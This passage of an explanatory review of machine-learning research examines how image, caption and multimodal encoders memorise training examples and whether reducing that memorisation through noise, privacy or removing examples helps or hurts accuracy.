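total loss = (1 − λ) × usual loss − λ × average distance between views

The minus sign makes the new term push two views of a picture apart, and λ sets how strongly. On both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a larger λ lowered the memorisation score and the probe accuracy. This is weak evidence that the encoder needed to memorise, because the new term pushes apart the views of every picture, including typical ones. A probe can recognise a bee in a new crop only if different crops of bees have similar representations, so the new term would lower probe accuracy even if nothing had been memorised.

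Differential privacy has similar side effects. Its strength is set by a number called ε, with smaller values being stricter. Probe accuracy for an MAE encoder on CIFAR-10 fell from 69.4% without privacy to 54.2% at ε = 20 and 33.7% at ε = 8, and memorisation fell too. The noise added in private training also interferes with learning general features. This effect was probably stronger than usual here because CIFAR-10 was too small for the large batches that private training normally uses, and noise averages out less in smaller batches.

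Across ordinary training runs, encoders that memorise more also tend to be more accurate. When MAE hid 75% of each picture, its memorisation score was 0.307 and its accuracy 67.4%, and both were lower when it hid 50% or 90%. Larger ResNets also memorised more and were more accurate. The reason could be that a better encoder learns more from all its training pictures, including the unusual ones. During a single run, accuracy levelled off after a few hundred passes while memorisation kept rising, so at least the later memorisation produced no visible gain in accuracy.

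### Captions as a middle case

A caption acts partly as a label, because someone chose it and it can be wrong. But it is much less restrictive than a class name, and CLIP learns from captions with a contrastive loss. CLIPMem, the score from *Captured by Captions*, compares how well a picture and its caption match in models trained on the pair and in models trained without it.

Pairs with wrong captions have the highest CLIPMem scores, followed by pairs with unusual pictures. Wang and colleagues confirmed the effect of wrong captions by planting some. In one of the most memorised pairs in the original data, the caption writer reported being unable to see an image. The least memorised pairs have clear and specific captions, such as one describing a yellow and blue fire hydrant surrounded by leaves.

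The group also applied SSLMem to CLIP's image encoder and to a DINO encoder trained on the same photographs. Of the 500 pictures each encoder memorised most, 47 appeared on both lists, about the same as the 50 expected by chance. One reason could be that a caption can make an ordinary picture hard to match. Another could be that CLIP does not train directly on matching two views of a picture, so SSLMem may detect little of what its image encoder memorises.

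CLIP's UnitMem scores fall between DINO's and a classifier's. Its early layers are less sensitive to single pictures than DINO's, and its later layers are more sensitive than DINO's but less sensitive than a classifier's. A classifier's later layers could have high UnitMem because they contain units that detect whole classes, so the same may be true of CLIP's.

Unlike the image-only encoders, CLIP often became more accurate as its memorisation score fell. Wang and colleagues varied the captions during training, or added random noise to the text representations, with these results:

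| Training | CLIPMem | Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One caption per picture | 0.438 | 63.1% |
| Five captions, used equally often | 0.423 | 64.9% |
| Noise of size 0.15 | 0.417 | 65.3% |
| Noise of size 0.30 | 0.447 | 61.5% |
| Noise of size 1.00 | 0.504 | 51.9% |

The gains are about two points, and results vary by nearly one point between runs. Choosing among the five captions at random, instead of using each equally often, lowered memorisation among the top-scoring pairs but gave an accuracy of only 62.4%, so less memorisation did not guarantee improvement. Like the original SSLMem averages, CLIPMem averages are divided by the range of the scores, so a small drop in the average could come from a change in the most extreme pairs.

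Removing pairs gave a clearer result. Accuracy rose sharply as the group removed up to 100 of the most memorised pairs from the COCO photographs, then began to fall as it removed more. Between 400 and 800 removals, accuracy dropped below the level reached by removing the same number of pairs at random. On CC3M, a set of web pictures, this happened between 1,600 and 3,200 removals.

### Adding sound and video

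Wang and colleagues used MultiMem, their June 2026 extension of CLIPMem, to find the most memorised examples in models trained on video and sound. A video with a completely dark screen and a caption about hydroponic fluid pressure was the most memorised example in a model trained on video and text. It ranked 36th in a model that also received sound, because the speaker mentions the fluid pressure, so the sound matches the caption. The second most memorised example in the model with sound showed two animated characters, with two voices in conversation and the title "a character hunting for love". Its images, sound and title had little to do with each other.

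The group argues that training on more types of data makes memorisation depend less on captions and more on patterns, as in self-supervised encoders. In AudioCLIP, which trains on sounds, images and text, UnitMem in the image encoder was closer to DINO's than CLIP's was. This is a rather special case, because the images were spectrograms, which are pictures of the sounds. A second experiment gave a similar result using ordinary photographs and speech generated from their captions.

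The researchers then tried to reduce memorisation by adding noise to the representations of only some examples. This is a better test than adding noise to every example, because the same amount of noise can be added to other examples for comparison. In the table, retrieval is how often the correct text is among the model's five best matches for a sound and an image. Zero-shot accuracy is measured by matching examples to class names without further training.

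| Examples given noise | Retrieval | Zero-shot accuracy | MultiMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 25.4% | 0.332 |
| Random | 37.2% | 25.5% | 0.329 |
| Least memorised | 36.1% | 25.0% | 0.338 |
| Highest loss | 39.9% | 30.9% | 0.280 |
| Most memorised | 43.3% | 35.1% | 0.262 |

Adding noise to random examples did almost nothing, so the improvement depended on which examples received it. But the examples where noise helped were often badly matched, so it may have worked by weakening a misleading training signal, with lower memorisation as a side effect.

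### Why captions seem to reverse the result

The most likely reason is that captions can be wrong. Many of the most memorised pairs have bad captions, so removing them helps, but removing more starts to take away unusual but correct pairs. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation with a classifier by giving 200 CIFAR-10 pictures wrong labels, training a vision transformer and removing the most memorised pictures. Probe accuracy on ImageNet rose until they had removed about 200 pictures, then fell. From about 3,200 removals onwards, it was lower than after removing pictures at random.

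The main text of the same paper contrasts CLIP with supervised learning, where it says removing memorised examples always does more harm than removing random ones. Its own classifier experiment contradicts this, as does the SVHN experiment by Jiang and colleagues, in which accuracy first rose and then fell as more examples were removed. The effect of removal probably depends on whether the training set has many wrong targets or few. An unlabelled picture has no label or caption that could be wrong, so removing the most memorised pictures from an image-only encoder's training set may take away useful ones from the start.

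Whether memorisation appears to help also depends on the score. When Wang and colleagues added noise to all three types of data in AudioCLIP, retrieval improved from 36.9% to 43.1%, while MultiMem fell and SSLMem rose. SSLMem is the score used for image-only encoders, in which memorisation and performance also tend to rise together. Some of the conflict therefore comes from using the word "memorisation" for two different measurements.

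The methods of reducing memorisation also differ. Using five captions for each picture gives CLIP more information, and adding moderate noise to badly matched examples leaves the rest of the training unchanged, whereas differential privacy and the penalty on matching views interfere with learning from every picture. An image-only encoder might not lose accuracy if the method targeted only its most memorised pictures.

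Wrong captions cannot be the full explanation, because the blended pictures in the SimCLR experiment harmed the encoder without any labels or captions. It would be useful to know the SSLMem scores of those pictures. If they are high, the most memorised pictures in an image-only encoder can include harmful ones, and removing a few hundred might help, as it does with captions. If they are low, SSLMem would not be a good way to find pictures that harm an encoder.
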